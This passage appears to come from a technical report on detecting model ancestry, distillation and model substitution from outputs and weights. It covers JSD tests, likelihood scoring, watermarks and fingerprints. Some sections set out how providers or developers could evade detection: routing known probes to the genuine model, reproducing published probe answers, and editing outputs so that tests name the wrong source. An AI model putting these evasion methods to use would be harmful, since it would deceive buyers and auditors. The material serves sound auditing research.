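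Ritch also used weights to check 101 parents listed on Hugging Face, and two of them looked unrelated to their supposed children. Eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but were much closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, at a distance of no more than 0.004 compared with 0.287. TokenPrint missed this same distinction between a base and its tuned version for two of its five students.

Extensive retraining can still hide ancestry from a comparison of weights. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B and training the smaller model by distillation. Ritch measured a weight distance of 1.565 between the two, almost the same as the median of 1.568 for independent models, though Zhu and colleagues found the connection by comparing individual layers. The two pairs of this kind that Ritch tested also had similar outputs, with a median PhyloLM distance of 0.441, compared with 0.779 for independent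 models from the same laboratory. But some of that similarity may have come from distillation rather than inherited weights.

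## Can output distances show that one model was distilled from another?

Distillation trains a student on a teacher's outputs without copying the teacher's weights. The student often starts from a base model unrelated to the teacher, so its outputs reflect both models, and a clustering tree may show only its relationship to the base model.

### A student that stays close to its base

Take the invented models A and C again. Suppose that C is the base model, A is the teacher, and distillation leaves a student that answers like C 70% of the time and like A 30% of the time:

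| Model | "7" | "3" | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (base) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A (teacher) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Student | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The JSD is 0.042 bits between the student and its base, C, and 0.179 bits between the student and its teacher, A. A clustering procedure would therefore join the student to C, and the tree would show no sign of the distillation from A. With these two models, the student would have to answer like A more than half the time before the tree grouped it with A.

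The evidence of distillation is that the student has moved. C was 0.365 bits from A, and the student is only 0.179 bits from A. To measure this movement, an investigator needs a reference model, which is an earlier or undistilled relative of the suspected student. For each candidate teacher, the investigator then calculates:

fall = JSD(teacher, reference) − JSD(teacher, student)

With C as the reference, the other two invented models can serve as rival candidates:

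| Candidate teacher | JSD to base | JSD to student | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true teacher) | 0.365 | 0.179 | 0.186 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.163 | 0.170 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.041 | −0.031 |

D is the closest candidate to the student because it resembles the base. B is next, although the student never saw its answers. The true teacher, A, therefore ranks last by distance but first by the fall in divergence. Its lead over B is small because B resembles A, so moving towards A also moves the student towards B. If the investigator measured the fall as a percentage of the original divergence, B would rank slightly ahead of A, at 51.1% against 50.8%.

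Joint convexity, the property that explained the effect of pooling, guarantees a minimum fall for a student of this kind. If a share w of its answers follows the teacher and the rest follow the base, then:

JSD(teacher, student) ≤ (1 − w) × JSD(teacher, base)

A 30% share must therefore lower the divergence by at least 30%, and in this example the drop is 51%. Real training does not mix two distributions this neatly, so the guarantee applies only to the example.

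A small amount of distillation also changes the student's JSD from A more than its JSD from the base. If only 3% of the student's answers followed A, its JSD from the base would be 0.0006 bits, but its JSD from A would have fallen by 0.024 bits, about 40 times as much. Doubling a small share roughly doubles this fall but quadruples the JSD from the base.

### The same idea with likelihoods

Rawat and colleagues carried out the main test of this reasoning, using likelihoods instead of the JSD. They collect each candidate teacher's answers to a set of prompts and measure how probable those answers are under the student and under the reference model. For an answer y that candidate T gave to prompt x, the score is:

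score = −(ℓ_S(x, y) − ℓ_R(x, y))

Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, S is the student and R is the reference. A positive score means the student assigns the answer a higher probability than the reference does. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher.

The score is closely related to the fall in divergence. If answers are one token long, its average over the teacher's answers is:

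Σ t(y) log(s(y)/r(y)) = D(T‖R) − D(T‖S)

This is the fall in the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the teacher. The teacher's probabilities cancel out, so the investigator needs only text from the teacher, and a closed model such as Claude can be a candidate. The investigator also needs the probabilities that the student and the reference give to supplied text. Rawat and colleagues call this black-box access, but many commercial services do not provide it.

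The invented models show why the reference matters:

| Candidate | Average log₂-probability under the student | Gain over the base |
|---|---|---|
| A (true teacher) | −1.84 | +1.00 |
| B | −1.89 | +0.85 |
| D | −1.45 | −0.11 |

The student assigns the highest probability to D's answers because it still has much of its base model's behaviour, and D resembles that base model. Subtracting the base model's log-probabilities from the student's removes this advantage and puts A first.

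### Nineteen students and four candidates

Rawat and colleagues kept 19 of their 24 students, leaving out those that distillation had not improved. Each student's own base was the reference. The candidates were the three real teachers and Google's Gemma-3-27B, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. If a student had trained on one set of mathematics prompts, the researchers tested it with the other. The table gives the share of students whose teacher each measure identified:

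| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher | GPT-OSS-120B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences, no reference | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Embedding similarity, no reference | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Likelihood, no reference | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared word sequences, with reference | 88% | 67% | 17% |
| Embedding similarity, with reference | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Likelihood, with reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

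The two text measures that don't use a reference seem excellent for Llama's students and useless for GPT-OSS's. A measure that matched almost every student to Llama would produce the same pattern, so the 100% accuracy on Llama's students is weak evidence that either measure detects distillation.

Adding a reference helped the text measures with Qwen's students, but the measures still failed with GPT-OSS's students. This matters for a JSD-based test because someone who sees only sampled text cannot calculate the likelihood score. The text measures compared whole responses. Comparing one-word answers or next-token probabilities might work better, but Rawat and colleagues did not try either.

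The likelihood method still matched every student trained on mathematics answers to the right teacher when the test prompts asked for code.

The signal also appeared very early in training. Rawat and colleagues saved a copy of one student after every 16 training examples. After 32 examples, the method identified the right teacher in all three versions of the experiment. Training began at a learning rate close to zero, so the first 16 examples left the student unchanged, and in effect a single update to the weights was enough.

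A correct match is therefore weak evidence of how much the student learned from the teacher. Training on a few dozen of a model's answers might produce the same match as training on millions. These 32 examples also came at the end of the student's training. The same number scattered through a large training set would presumably leave a much weaker signal.

### Conditions that weaken the signal

The method's accuracy depends on the choice of reference model. For students that began as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and were distilled from GPT-OSS, the method was always right when the reference was an Instruct model, even one from the previous generation, and always wrong when it was a base model. A base model also differs from the student by Meta's own instruction tuning, which can hide the smaller change from distillation.

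Unusual instructions to the teacher also cause errors. Rawat and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a specialised prompt template that changes its style, trained four students on the answers, and then tested them against answers that Llama gave without the template. Accuracy fell to 50%. It recovered to 75%, or three of the four students, when the researchers showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers before asking for new ones. The true teacher's new answers were then more like those the student had been trained on.

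The third problem is that the method can fail on models that reason before answering if it uses only their final answers. Rawat and colleagues tested six models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's outputs. Given ten candidate teachers, including two versions of Claude Opus, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models. When it used only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, it identified R1 for none of them. On one set of prompts, R1's full outputs averaged 5,086 words and its final answers only 284, so leaving out the reasoning removed most of the text that the seven models had learned to imitate.

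This is a serious limit for investigating closed models, many of which show only final answers or summaries of their reasoning. But the zero comes from testing students on a different kind of text than they were trained on. The method identified all the students of Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote no separate reasoning. A student trained only on a closed model's visible answers might therefore be easier to match than the R1 result suggests.

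### Was there a teacher at all?

Naming the best candidate assumes that the teacher is among the candidates, which may not be true in a real investigation. To allow for this, Rawat and colleagues report distillation only if the margin between the two highest average scores exceeds a threshold. They tested each of the 19 students on both sets of prompts, once with its true teacher among the candidates and once without, for a total of 76 cases.

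A threshold fitted to all 76 cases classified 85.5% of them correctly. Fitting it without one of the four starting models and testing it on that model's students gave 82.9% accuracy. Leaving out one teacher instead gave 60.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Leaving out a teacher also produced five false detections in 19 tests with the true teacher removed, while leaving out a starting model produced none.

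The margin depends heavily on the teacher. Margins were large for GPT-OSS and Qwen3-8B, which write out their reasoning, and the full statistical test detected all 12 of their students but only one of Llama's seven. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students would flag too many others. The threshold that did best on the controlled students was right in only 53.6% of cases involving the seven R1 students. Fitting the threshold to six of those seven and testing it on the remaining one raised the figure to 92.9%, but an investigator can do this only with other known students of the same teacher.

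The margin also depends on which other models are candidates. In the invented example, the likelihood score of A, the true teacher, is 0.15 bits above B's. If the investigator leaves A out, B's score is 0.96 bits above D's. The wrong teacher then has a margin more than six times as large as the right one had, because no remaining candidate scores close to B. This did not happen with the R1 students. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1 from the candidates, no other model passed the test.

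The method also assumes that the student learned from a single teacher's answers in the last stage of training. A developer may instead use several teachers, or have one model rewrite another's answers. If one model rewrote another's answers, Rawat and colleagues do not know which of the two the method would name. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares two candidate teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, by the probabilities they give to parts of a student's reasoning. This comparison could to some extent identify the true teacher of two DeepSeek students, but the paper leaves open how to separate the contributions of several teachers.

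### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the company knows the answer. They call the results a preliminary exploration that cannot support definite conclusions.

The clearest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. With the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 was the top candidate on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next. The dates are consistent with distillation, since R1 came out in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. However, Alibaba may have changed much else between the two versions. Training QwQ to write longer reasoning of its own could also have made R1's long reasoning more probable.

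For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller model from about a year earlier, so the comparison also reflects other changes DeepSeek made to its models and training in that time. GPT-OSS had no suitable reference. When the researchers used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. If those two models had learned from o1, the same result could arise because OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on o1's outputs.

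Rawat and colleagues also looked for o1's habit of using unusual characters, such as typographic bullets, more often than other models do. They made a second version of o1's answers in which a plain-text code replaced each unusual character. They then measured how much the replacement raised the student's loss and subtracted the increase in the reference model's loss. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students that they had trained on o1's outputs, and at most 0.037 for nine models with no expected connection to o1.

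DeepSeek-R1 had a difference of 0.937, and the GPT-OSS models had differences between 0.32 and 0.83. These values are many times larger than those for the known students, which could mean that the models were trained much more heavily on o1's outputs, or that the references were too old or too different for the scale to apply. The researchers treat the check as a reason to investigate further.

### Similarity scores without a reference

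In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. Lee and colleagues interpret a higher score as a higher degree of distillation.

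As a check, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on their evaluation data and scored it after each pass. On one set of prompts, the score rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. This is good evidence that training on a model's answers raises the score. But a high score does not prove that a model was trained this way, because shared data or similar ideas about what makes a helpful answer could also raise it. The ranking of different companies' models also lacks the reference point that this check had, which was the same model at an earlier stage of training.

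Absolute similarity was a poor way to identify the teacher in a test where the true teacher was known. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the answers of five teachers. A classifier that used only the similarity between a student's text and a teacher's had an average AUC of about 0.52, barely above chance. The probability each teacher assigned to the student's text was also unreliable. For example, Gemma assigned much lower probability to some summaries by its own student than to summaries by other teachers' students.

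Grammatical patterns identified a student model's teacher more reliably. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counted common sequences of four parts of speech. A classifier trained on the teachers' sequences identified the correct teacher about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Classifiers that used the words themselves did slightly worse on most tasks.

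An investigator could calculate a JSD from the frequencies of these patterns as easily as from one-word answers. The patterns recur often even in long responses, so they would avoid much of the saturation that makes whole responses hard to compare. But the GPT-2 students all started from the same base model, so the experiment does not show how well the patterns would work across different base models.

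### Expert signatures

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest that a student picks up some of its teacher's routing patterns. They measure how often each expert handles each kind of task and which experts tend to work together. Experts have no natural order, so the researchers try to match one model's experts with the other's before comparing them.

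An outsider cannot see the routing inside a closed model, so the researchers train an open mixture-of-experts model to imitate the closed model's answers to 280 prompts, then examine the routing in this substitute.

One test used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and nine pairs of students. Both students in a pair trained on the same subject, but only one learned from R1's answers, and the goal was to identify that student. With a substitute for the teacher only, accuracy was 94% averaged over four kinds of task, which corresponds to eight of the nine pairs. With substitutes for the students as well, accuracy was 100%.

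Simpler comparisons of text did nearly as well. A classifier trained to recognise R1's writing averaged 88%. Li and colleagues report an average of 54% for text-embedding similarity, but their results for the four kinds of task (50%, 100%, 67% and 100%) average 79%. With only nine pairs, the difference between eight correct and six or seven could easily be chance.

The substitutes are also trained only on a closed model's text, so they cannot add information about ancestry that the text did not contain, although they may make that information easier to measure. The task was easier than a real investigation, too, because the researchers knew that exactly one model in each pair was a student of R1. The other student had the same design and subject matter and served as a control, which owners of suspected models do not supply.

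### What still separates a student from its teacher

In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) asked how easily an observer can tell a student's answers from its teacher's. Hasan distilled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 0.5-billion one, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion one, training each student on 4,000 answers and using another 1,000 prompts for testing.

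| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning, Qwen | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Similarity of meaning, Llama | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Accuracy of a trained classifier, Qwen | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy of a trained classifier, Llama | 64.9% | 54.5% |

The classifier predicted from a prompt and an answer whether the answer came from the teacher or the student. For the Qwen pair, Hasan also showed a different language model two answers to the same prompt and asked it to pick the teacher's. Counting only the cases where its choice did not depend on the order of the answers, it was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% after. The remaining differences were clearest for prompts about style and format, prompts with typing errors or other noise, and technical questions.

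The classifier's accuracy on the Qwen pair implies, by the earlier inequality, an average JSD of at least 0.236 bits before distillation and at least 0.028 bits after. The true values are probably much higher, because the JSD gets close to its maximum when whole responses are compared. The classifier's accuracy fell because the differences became harder for it to find, so the JSD may not have fallen by a similar amount.

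A student can still differ detectably from its teacher after training on thousands of the teacher's answers, so a test that tells them apart is not evidence against distillation. In Hasan's experiment, the first 500 answers produced most of the change, raising the Qwen student's semantic similarity to its teacher from 0.788 to 0.834. Training on all 4,000 raised it only to about 0.862. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to how many answers a developer collected.

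The teacher and student in both pairs came from the same family, so they were already fairly similar before distillation. Hasan did not include students of a different teacher, so it is unclear how much of the change was specific to the teacher and how much any similar training would have caused.

### What a JSD test would need

No published study appears to have used a fall in the JSD to detect distillation between language models. Researchers have used the JSD to describe distillation they carried out themselves. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares the mean JSD between teachers and students with the mean JSD for control models. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) records the JSD between a student's and a teacher's next-token probabilities, using the 20 most probable tokens from each. The teacher was known in both studies, so neither tested whether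 an outsider could identify it.

Bruckner's method is the closest, but Bruckner did not test for distillation. Based on their one-word answers, two models from other developers, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and inclusionAI's Ling-2.6-1T, were well inside the Qwen neighbourhood. Their position could come from Qwen's weights, Qwen's outputs, or data that all three developers used. To look for distillation, an investigator would need to measure an earlier version of each model and check whether the later version had moved more towards Qwen than towards other models.

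Many changes other than distillation reduce distances, so it is essential to compare how far a model moves towards each candidate. In the invented example, sampling the base model C at temperature 2 lowers the JSD between C and A from 0.365 to 0.226 bits. This is three quarters of the fall that distillation produced, without any training. The JSD between C and B falls by almost the same amount, so the change is not specific to A. The student and the reference therefore need the same prompts, temperature and, as far as possible, system prompt.

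Controls can show how closely a model's outputs would match the suspected teacher's if it had not learned from that teacher. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), a study of programs that classify encrypted internet traffic, found that every student's scores correlated more strongly with teacher A's than with teacher B's, even for a student that had learned from neither (0.749 against 0.707). Compared with that student, two distilled students had each moved towards their own teacher, by 0.007 and 0.026. For models that handle images as well as text, *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) also uses reference models to account for overlapping training data and easy tasks.

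Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, turn such controls into a statistical test. The teacher was a Qwen model, and every student began as Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 50 controls on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers that did not come from it. They then scored how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. The test gives a p-value, the estimated chance that an independently trained model would score at least as high as the suspect:

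p = (1 + number of independent controls that score at least as high) / (number of independent controls + 1)

With 50 independent controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The test gave this p-value for every distilled suspect and flagged none of the independent suspects.

Each question alone separated the two groups weakly, with an AUC of at most 0.67, but all 500 together separated them perfectly. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, an AUC of 0.67 would put the group averages about 0.6 standard deviations apart, and adding up 500 such scores would put the averages of the totals about 14 standard deviations apart. Averaging over many probes could improve a JSD test in the same way, though answers to similar probes are not independent.

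Chen and Du point out that training the controls may be expensive and must follow the suspect's training procedure, and that the test questions must come from the suspect's training data. Their independent controls also learned from reference answers rather than from another model's reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the test can distinguish a student of the suspected teacher from a student of another, and an accusation against a particular company depends on that distinction. A JSD test would also need controls trained on rival teachers' outputs.

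More similar candidates take more samples to tell apart. In the invented example, with 30 answers from each model to one probe, the estimated fall in distance to A has a standard error of about 0.10 bits, compared with a true fall of 0.186. Averaging over 40 independent, equally informative probes reduces the error to about 0.016. A, the true teacher, leads its lookalike B by only 0.016 bits. The standard error of that lead is about 0.035 bits with one probe, which is too large to separate them, and about 0.006 with 40, which is probably small enough.

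Rawat and colleagues' 19 student models would be a good first test, because their teachers and base models are known and the likelihood score identified every teacher. If investigators could identify the same teachers from a fall in the JSD of short answers, they could also examine suspected student models whose owners return only text.

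## Does the method still work when a model has been disguised?

Developers who have copied or distilled a model may want to hide that they did, and services that sell one model under another's name may want to hide the substitution. Renaming a model doesn't change the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between it and other models, because JSD is calculated only from outputs. Altering the outputs can weaken the evidence or make an unrelated model look like the source.

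### Changing the name, the outputs or the weights

| Change | Output distribution | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Same | Same |
| Edited answers, or some requests sent to another model | Different | Same |
| Rearranged weights | Same | Different |
| Fine-tuning, quantization, pruning or merging | Different | Different |

A renamed model should still appear next to the original in a clustering tree, as the branded endpoint that matched Qwen did, unless a hidden system prompt has changed its answers.

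A model's outputs can also be altered without any intent to disguise it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one provider's interface dropped the space at the start of each answer from Mistral 7B. Gao and colleagues' test compares answers position by position, so it flagged this endpoint in every trial. After Zhu, Ye and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

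Rearranging a model's weights can make a simple comparison of weights fail, but not a comparison of outputs. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) tested this on adapters, small sets of extra weights that some kinds of fine-tuning add to a model. The rearranged adapters gave equivalent outputs, so detection worked as before. The changes in the last row of the table are harder to handle. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists them as the main changes that a fingerprint (a pattern meant to identify a model and its descendants) must survive.

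### Editing both models' answers, or only one's

Suppose a program edits every answer before the investigator sees it, using a rule T that depends only on the answer and perhaps on chance. The data-processing inequality states that applying the same rule to both models cannot raise their JSD:

JSD(T(P), T(Q)) ≤ JSD(P, Q)

This is because the JSD measures how much one answer reveals about which of two models wrote it. A program that alters the answer without knowing which model wrote it can remove some of that information but can't add any.

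The inequality doesn't apply if the program edits only one model's answers. Suppose the rule turns half of all "7" answers into "3". For the invented models A, B and C, the results are:

| Pair | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|
| A and C, neither edited | 0.365 |
| A and C, both edited | 0.315 |
| A unedited and A edited | 0.104 |
| B unedited and A edited | 0.051 |

The edited copy of A is now closer to B than to A, so an investigator who looked for the nearest model would name the wrong source. A rule that replaced every answer could give the copy any distribution, but smaller edits have a limited effect. This copy is at a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.323 from the original, so by the triangle inequality, its distance from any other model can have changed by at most 0.323.

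The data-processing inequality applies to edits made to finished answers, but not to changes in how a model produces them. For example, lowering the temperature of both A and C raised the JSD between them.

Investigators can use the inequality by applying the same clean-up to every model's answers. Removing spaces, capitalization and punctuation cancels formatting changes that affect only one endpoint.

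### Three kinds of dishonest provider

Bruckner distinguishes three kinds of provider that might serve a different model from the one they advertise. An oblivious provider substitutes the model without looking at what customers ask. A filtering provider recognises known test questions and sends those to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to reproduce the genuine model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions.

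Bruckner argues that fully emulating another model defeats the purpose of the disguise, because matching that model's output distributions on arbitrary prompts amounts to running it. This is true if the investigator has unlimited probes that the provider can't predict. If no prompt can distinguish the endpoint from the advertised model, the buyer is getting the behaviour they paid for, whatever produces it.

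The argument fails for a small, known set of probes. Bruckner published all 40, and an endpoint could reproduce the answers and their frequencies from a short table, without running a language model. One-word answers also test little of what buyers need, so an endpoint could match them all and still write worse code than the advertised model.

Bruckner's remedy is to reword or translate the questions for each audit. Bruckner has not yet tested whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes, but an investigator can avoid assuming that they do by giving the reference models the new wording too. The probes are cheap enough to rerun on those models.

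A provider might also be prepared for only 90% of the questions an investigator could choose, in which case 40 random probes would include about four it wasn't prepared for. Suppose the endpoint differs on those four as much as two different models typically do in Bruckner's data, and looks genuine on the rest. The average JSD would be about 0.17, much closer to the 0.14 typical of a genuine match than to the 0.46 typical of different models. Investigators should therefore examine the probes individually as well as averaging them.

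Estimating a JSD from counts requires many answers to the same question, and this repetition can reveal the test, since ordinary customers rarely ask for a random number 30 times. The rank test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues avoids this repetition by sending each of 100 real user prompts to the endpoint only once. The investigator runs the advertised model locally, collects 100 answers to each prompt, and scores both the local and endpoint answers by how predictable their words are to the local model. If the endpoint serves the same model, the ranks of its answers among the local ones should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

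The researchers also considered providers that mix two models. In the invented example, a service that sends one request in ten to C and the rest to A is only 0.006 bits from A, closer than B is. They measured how often the test detected a substitution, averaged over every possible share of substituted answers. False alarms alone would give a score of about 0.05:

| Substitute | Average detection rate |
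|---|---|
| 8-bit version of the same model | 0.05–0.13 |
| 4-bit version of the same model | 0.39–0.64 |
| Same model with a hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 0.86–0.90 |

The test barely detects 8-bit quantization. This is a weakness for a buyer who wants the exact model, but it suggests that a quantized copy would still be easy to match with its original. The researchers did not try the test against a provider that knew how it worked. The test also requires a local copy of the advertised model, so it cannot be used for closed models.

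All three kinds of provider are trying to resemble a particular model, but a developer who wants to hide a model's ancestry only has to make it look different from its source. Bruckner's argument about emulation doesn't rule this out, because the developer can do it without running another model.

### How well detectors recognise altered descendants

Output-based tests missed most related pairs in a collection of 149 models built to include versions altered by fine-tuning, merging, distillation and system prompts (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reading Between the Lines*). Each test was allowed 200 queries per model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, five output-based methods detected between 23% and 37% of related pairs. The test of Gao and colleagues, the closest of the five to a JSD comparison, detected 33%. A method that uses a model's internal activity detected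 63%.

The researchers' own method, which measures how answers change when a few words of the prompt are replaced with similar ones, performed best of the five. Its AUC was 0.720, far below the 0.979 or more that Wu and colleagues obtained, though Wu and colleagues used random unrelated pairs, which were probably easier to reject.

Unusual prompts may reveal more evidence of ancestry. Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, reason that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles common text and has little effect on its responses to very improbable strings. Each of their fingerprints pairs one of these strings with the model's reply. The owner needs the original model's weights to find the fingerprints, but only needs to query the suspect model to check for them.

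Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets each, and on average between 93% and 100% of the fingerprints still worked. With the more robust versions of the method, all of them still worked after three successive rounds of fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. The results were weaker on nine descendants of Llama 2 7B published by other developers, where between 20% and 100% of the fingerprints worked, with an average of 60%. None worked on five unrelated models. The success rate fell sharply after 4-bit quantization, which also reduced the model's general ability.

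Wu and colleagues got slightly better results with random words than with benchmark questions, which fits the same reasoning. An investigator using the JSD could include some improbable prompts, although nobody appears to have tested whether this makes the distances more robust to fine-tuning.

Improbable prompts are also easy to recognise. A filter that accepted 95% of ordinary prompts rejected all the original fingerprint prompts. When Tsai and colleagues made the prompts more natural, the filter rejected only 20% of them, but the share that still worked after fine-tuning fell from 100% to 80%. They say distillation and other strong changes can also erase the fingerprints.

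### What a watermark adds

A provider can watermark a model's text by using a secret key to influence the random choice of each token. A student trained on that text can pick up traces of the watermark, and the provider can look for them because unrelated models would not be expected to share the pattern. Most of the schemes that Chang and colleagues tested preserve the teacher's overall next-token probabilities, so an ordinary JSD comparison is not designed to detect them.

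Their detector compares the real key with 999 decoys:

1. The owner generates text from the teacher under each key.
2. A small open model serves as a measuring instrument. For each set of text, the owner calculates the direction in which training on it would move that model's weights.
3. The owner does the same for the suspect's answers.
4. The owner removes the directions that ordinary models have in common, then ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

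If the suspect model had no contact with the watermarked text, the real key should be equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.001.

Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 students for each version of the watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark's pattern depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier method that counts favoured tokens detected 29% and 1%, respectively. Most of the missed students had failed to learn the teacher's task.

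This approach needs the cooperation of the teacher's owner, who must have watermarked the text before the student's developer collected it, must still have the key, and must be able to generate more text under the decoys. Building the set of 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on one graphics processor, though the owner can reuse it to test many suspects. The watermarked text must also make up much of the student's training data. With the three-token watermark and a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples were watermarked, and exceeded 90% once three quarters were.

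The questions also have to match what the student learned. The same test detected 83% of students trained on mathematics when the questions came from the same dataset, but 4% with coding questions and 1% with general chat. A negative result therefore applies only to the subject tested.

### Why evidence can remain in the weights

Chang and colleagues also changed the students after distillation and repeated the test, again with the three-token watermark and a 1% false-positive rate:

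| Later change | Change in mathematics accuracy (percentage points) | Students detected from text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% |
| 8-bit quantization | −0.7 | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization, two methods | −25.3 and −29.5 | 25% and 79% |
| Pruning 10% of the weights | +6.6 | 94% |
| Pruning 30% of the weights | −41.8 | 26% |
| Reinforcement learning, three tasks | −0.3 to +0.5 | 93–100% |
| Further fine-tuning, two datasets | +2.4 and +6.0 | 1% and 4% |

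Heavy compression weakened detection but also ruined the student's performance. Further fine-tuning on unwatermarked text almost eliminated detection and left the student slightly better at mathematics. A detector with access to the weights still identified 95% of the compressed students and 100% of the fine-tuned ones, but it also used the student's original training examples, which an outside investigator would rarely have.

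To see where the evidence remained, the researchers trained two copies of a base model on text from the same teacher, watermarked for one copy and unmarked for the other. The difference between the copies' weights shows the direction in which the watermark moves them. Only about 3% of the weight movement from students' later fine-tuning on reasoning text was along this direction. This fine-tuning changed what the students wrote without undoing much of the earlier change to their weights.

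The data-processing inequality gives a more general reason. A model computes its answers from its weights, so the answers cannot contain more information about the weights' origin than the weights do. Many sets of weights can also produce similar text. In one comparison, the weight-based fingerprint *SELF* (2025) still linked six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B to the original, including some that older weight-based measures missed.

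Access to the model's internals can also help against an adversary who knows the detection method. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) fingerprints the sequence of internal computations. In its tests, an adversary trained a model to avoid detection, knowing the entire method but not the owner's 200 private test texts. The fingerprint remained recognisable on those texts.

Merging a model with another can remove evidence from its weights. *FPEdit* (2025) plants a fingerprint by editing a model's weights. At least 99% of fingerprints survived when an unmarked model made up to 20% of the merged model, but only 58% survived at 30%.

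### Evidence that points to the wrong model

In the invented example, editing A's answers moved A towards B, even though B had no part in producing them. A search for the nearest model is most likely to mistake a model like B for the source when the true source is missing from the collection. *Who Trained This Adapter?* warns that an unseen close relative can prevent a test from answering "none of these".

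Watermark tests can also produce false positives. Chang and colleagues applied their 1,000 keys to text from 43 models that had never learned from the watermarked teacher. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of such cases, the median key flagged 4.3%, but the worst flagged 26%, about twice what chance would explain. An owner should therefore test their own key on models known to be unrelated before accusing anyone.

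People can also falsely claim to own a model. Tsai and colleagues propose that owners publish a cryptographic hash of each fingerprint before releasing a model, to prove later that they did not invent the fingerprint after seeing the suspect model's answers. But someone could plant a fingerprint in public text that a developer later uses for training, and then claim the resulting model. The researchers recommend using longer fingerprints and removing duplicates from training data, since a planted fingerprint has to appear repeatedly for a model to learn it.

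### A large distance does not clear a suspect

When a test misses most true descendants, failing to find a match is only weak evidence that a model is not a descendant. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a suspect model descends from a particular model. The best output-based method in the comparison by Shao and colleagues finds 37% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. At those rates, a match would raise the probability of descent to 97%, but the lack of a match would lower it only to 39%. If the suspect's developer had deliberately altered its outputs, the detection rate could be lower still, which would make the lack of a match even weaker evidence.

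Honest development can have the same effect. It left Nvidia's Nemotron, a descendant of Llama, with one-word answers closer to Qwen's than to Llama's. A model far from every other in a tree may therefore be original, heavily retrained or disguised, and its distances alone are not enough to determine which.

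## How strong must the evidence be before two models are called related?

A clustering tree gives every model a position, even one with no relatives in the collection, and it has no error rate. Bootstrap support does not provide one, because it measures only how much a branch depends on the choice of probes. Methods that identify single models can also force a match. Parikh's method always picks one of 94 known models, so it assigns an unknown model to whichever one answers most similarly. Parikh has not tested a rule for rejecting unknown models.

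### What a test needs

A test lets an investigator decide, with a known risk of error, whether two models are similar enough to be called related. The investigator must first define "related". *Stemma* (2026), which tests pairs of language models, counts two models as related if they are the same model or one derives from the other, whatever their settings. Similar design, training or performance does not make them related under this definition.

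The investigator also needs controls, which are models that resemble the candidate parent but are unrelated to the suspect. They show how close an unrelated model's outputs come to the suspect's. The most informative controls share a developer or training data with the candidate, because those are the easiest to mistake for relatives of the suspect.

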